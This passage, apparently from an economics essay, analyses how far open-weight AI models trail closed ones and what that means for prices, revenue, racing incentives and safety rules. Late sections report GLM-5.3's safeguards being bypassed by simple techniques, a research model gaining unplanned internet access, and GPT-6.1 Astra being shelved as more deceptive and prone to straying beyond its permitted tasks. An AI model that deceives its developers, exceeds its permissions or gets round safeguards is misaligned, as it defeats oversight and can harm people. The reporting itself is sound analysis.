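| CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
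| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |

The true lag is probably near the top of this range or above it. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. All these figures also leave out unreleased closed models.

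### Who publishes the floor

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). The best American open model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon published it. This fits Mladenovic and colleagues' result that a laboratory gains more from publishing when it is behind.

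Publishers also withhold some models and information. Alibaba releases the weights of some of its Qwen models and sells others only as a service. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights eleven days later. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full description of the training data.

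These companies earn far less than the leaders. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV cites. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion, over 200 times Moonshot's.

Investors nevertheless valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. They presumably expect it to earn much more, and one way it could is by publishing less. Politics could also stop the floor from rising. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

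### Prices

Anyone may host an open model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Mozilla tracked the cheapest model that was about as good as GPT-4 and found that its price fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. The fall isn't guaranteed to continue. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek multiplied its prices for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in the list price of an open model. Customers can take the same weights to another host, which limits how far a publisher can raise its price.

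Price per unit of text can be misleading, because one model may need more text than another to finish the same job. AISI therefore compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about 40 percent as much. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 2 percent as much.

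### Use and revenue

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost about six times as much as open models, handled about 80 percent of the tokens and brought in more than 95 percent of the revenue. The monthly figures for 2026 are from Vercel, whose gateway connects other companies' software to AI models. The July figures were published in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures are reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

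| Platform and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Open models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent by Vercel's October index, heise online (2026) reported. Large companies started later but are moving the same way. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of the tokens enterprises send through the software company Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November.

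None of these platforms represents the whole market. OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of it, and people choose such services partly because they want to switch between models. The platforms' data exclude chatbot subscriptions, a large part of the leading companies' business. Vercel values every token at list price, so its spending figures ignore discounts.

Even on Vercel's gateway, closed models' revenue grew while open models took a larger share of spending. Total spending rose 37 percent in July. If open models' share went from just under 4 percent to 8.6 percent, spending on closed models still rose by about 30 percent. The average price per token fell 13.6 percent that month because customers moved to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, the average would have stayed almost flat, so closed sellers as a group were not cutting their prices to compete. In August the average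 price fell another 23.2 percent (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

Google lost the most, with its share of the gateway's tokens falling from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July. Much of the work it lost was in personal assistants, where DeepSeek's cheapest model was good enough. Anthropic, which had no model at the low end of the market, received 65 percent of all spending on 30 percent of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as those of other sellers, up from 3.4 times in June.

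Taylor's formula predicts a difference like this, because a seller can charge only for what its model adds to the free one. The formula also suggests that a rising floor may concentrate a market by reducing what sellers just above it can charge while the leader keeps its premium. But this evidence covers only one platform over four months, and Google may have lost customers for other reasons.

### What customers pay the leaders for

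Part of the premium for closed models reflects their greater ability. In one Mozilla test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving 5 percent that "may go to OpenAI or Anthropic". If that 5 percent is the hardest and most valuable work, it could still support a large frontier business.

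Another part of a leader's income does not depend on measured ability. Nagle and Yue found many customers paying for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. They estimate that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. Possible reasons for not switching include switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't separate these with their data. A leader would keep this income for a while even if it lost its lead, so the income belongs to base profit and not to the prize.

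Brand loyalty may be weaker among Vercel's customers, who can change models by editing one line of code. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for three weeks in June 2026. After it came back on July 1, daily use recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of about six weeks.

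If use of a model really halves every six weeks, about 78 percent of its lifetime use comes in the first three months and 95 percent in the first six. These percentages are calculated from Cawley's figure and are not his own. Most of the sales are therefore over before a free equivalent appears. In Taylor's model, the lag limited how long the company could sell an upgrade, but in this market newer models, many of them closed, usually end those sales first. The floor would have to trail by only weeks to shorten the selling period much further.

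The size of the premium also helps explain why a short lag hasn't made the leaders stop. In the example built on Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule, a leader stopped if the floor was less than ten months behind, and nearly all the measured lags are shorter than that. But the example assumed that a one-year lead would add only 50 percent to the leader's base profit, whereas Anthropic's price on Vercel's gateway is 340 percent above the average of the others.

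By the rule of thumb from that example, a leader with a 5 percent discount rate and a premium of 340 percent would stop only if the hazard were above 17 percent a year. This assumes the whole price difference is profit that depends on the lead. If only a quarter of it is, the threshold is still about 4 percent, twice the hazard in the example. These calculations are not in the sources. The lag in months is therefore a poor guide to the incentive to race unless we also know what customers will pay to avoid waiting that long.

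Investment has been rising too. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for AI infrastructure spending in 2025, more than 1 percent of US output. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that, by their measure, the time open models needed to catch up had fallen from 27 weeks to 13 in a year. Spending can evidently rise while open models catch up faster, though some of that infrastructure runs open models, and spending might have been higher still without them.

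### The DeepSeek episode

The release of DeepSeek's R1 on January 20, 2025 looks like a natural test of how leaders respond when the public floor rises suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model for step-by-step reasoning, at about a thirtieth of the cost. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier. A week after the release, Altman promised to bring some releases forward, as quoted earlier.

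OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, 2025. R1 doesn't seem to have hurried it, because Altman had written on January 17, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI had announced the full o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025. In February, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't release o3 separately, but he later changed his mind. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, only five weeks after R1, so it must have been in training before R1 came out.

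In a few weeks, a rival can change only the last steps before a release, including safety testing. Firms skip these steps in Choi and colleagues' model, so even a small change in release dates could matter. A fair test would compare OpenAI's internal schedules from before and after January 20, but these are not public.

The evidence on prices is mixed. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, down from $12 for its predecessor o1-mini, and let people without a subscription use the new model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as for the model before it. Prices for a given level of ability had already been falling for two years, so OpenAI might have cut its price even without R1.

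Investors at first expected R1 to reduce spending on computing, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value on January 27. But AI companies announced more spending. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, on January 21, too soon for it to be a response to R1. Meta said on January 24 that it would invest $60 to $65 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion on February 4, up from about $53 billion the year before.

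Amodei gave a reason for this in his late-January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that companies spend more on training when it becomes cheaper, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. This is consistent with Taylor's point that a better free model can lower the cost of an upgrade without changing the gain from it. The argument also suited his company, which was raising money to train larger models.

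Timing alone can't establish what R1 caused, partly because OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked well, and several laboratories then pursued the idea at once. Their models would have arrived close together whether or not any of them was free. A more informative test would compare products that R1 competed with directly, such as reasoning models, with products that it didn't affect, such as image generators.

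R1 may also have been a poor example of a floor. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work, unlike the open models of mid-2026. If they are right, rivals in early 2025 were reacting more to news and the prospect of losing customers than to actually losing them. The summer of 2026, when customers moved in large numbers, would be a better period to study.

OpenAI changed course on openness in August 2025 by releasing the weights of a language model, gpt-oss. CFG's *Beyond the binary* notes that it had not done so since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 is a plausible cause, and Altman had said that January that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source. If R1 was the cause, the public floor had led another supplier to help provide it, much like the race for prestige that a commenter on Taylor's post described.

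### Safety rules that depend on what is already available

A floor can change how much care a company takes even if it doesn't affect profits, because some companies' safety rules refer to what others have released. As described earlier, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival's release, though OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

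Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, such as a biological attack. If free models already make the plan possible, a new model doesn't uniquely enable it.

An example with invented numbers shows how such rules work. Suppose the yearly chance of serious misuse is 2 percent if everyone has a free model at capability level 4, rising to 5 percent at level 5 and 10 percent at level 6. A company accepts a release if it adds no more than 1 percentage point to this chance. The table gives the share of the added misuse that the company's safeguards must prevent.

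| Model the company wants to release | Best free model is at level 4 | Best free model is at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 67% | None |
| Level 6 | 88% | 80% |

When the floor reaches level 5, the company no longer needs any safeguards on a level 5 model, but its level 6 model still needs nearly as much protection as before. Under an all-or-nothing test like Meta's, the level 6 requirement wouldn't change at all, because the free model still can't do what the new one can. A floor that trails the frontier therefore relaxes these rules mainly for older models.

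Such a rule is weak because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each add 1 percentage point to the chance of misuse, every release passes the test, but the total increase is ten points. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel similarly call OpenAI's standard for releasing gpt-oss a moving target. OpenAI trained a copy of the model to behave maliciously, concluded that the copy was no more dangerous than existing models, and released the original. Petropoulos and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

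Which models count as available also matters. Petropoulos and colleagues say OpenAI's comparison covered closed models as well as open ones. A closed model with working safeguards gives an attacker much less than its raw ability suggests, and its developer can withdraw it. Comparing an open model with a closed one of equal ability can therefore make publishing the open model look safer than it is.

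When Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, according to TIME. It argued that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front, but said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A closed rival that draws level weakens that commitment, but a trailing public floor doesn't, because it never overtakes the leader.

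### When the floor itself is dangerous

The public capability floor rose considerably in the summer of 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and had given access only to selected defenders. By late August, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

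The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. So at least one company had kept its protections after a free equivalent became available, although Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from the comparison. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users.

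Cases like this are hard to fit into race models that assign all the danger to the most advanced system. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A shorter lag may reduce what a leader gains by racing, but it also leaves less time to find and fix vulnerabilities.

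However, open-weight models compare better with frontier models at some tasks than at others. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, while Axios reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages. A safety rule that refers to the public floor would need a separate measurement of it for each kind of danger.

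### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, a leading laboratory, slowed down twice in 2026 while the floor rose quickly. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It signed the White House Accord during this second pause.

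In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

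A rule that refers to the floor would not have helped OpenAI in either case, because the availability of a weaker free model doesn't make a deceptive one acceptable. The problems arose in systems more capable than any free model, and they concerned what the models did on their own rather than what they would let other people do.

It is harder to say whether the floor made these delays easier. An eleven-day pause uses up little of a three-month lead over a free model, and a leader with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has a lot to lose from an accident. But OpenAI would have had the same reasons to pause if no open models existed, and its nearest competitors were other closed laboratories.
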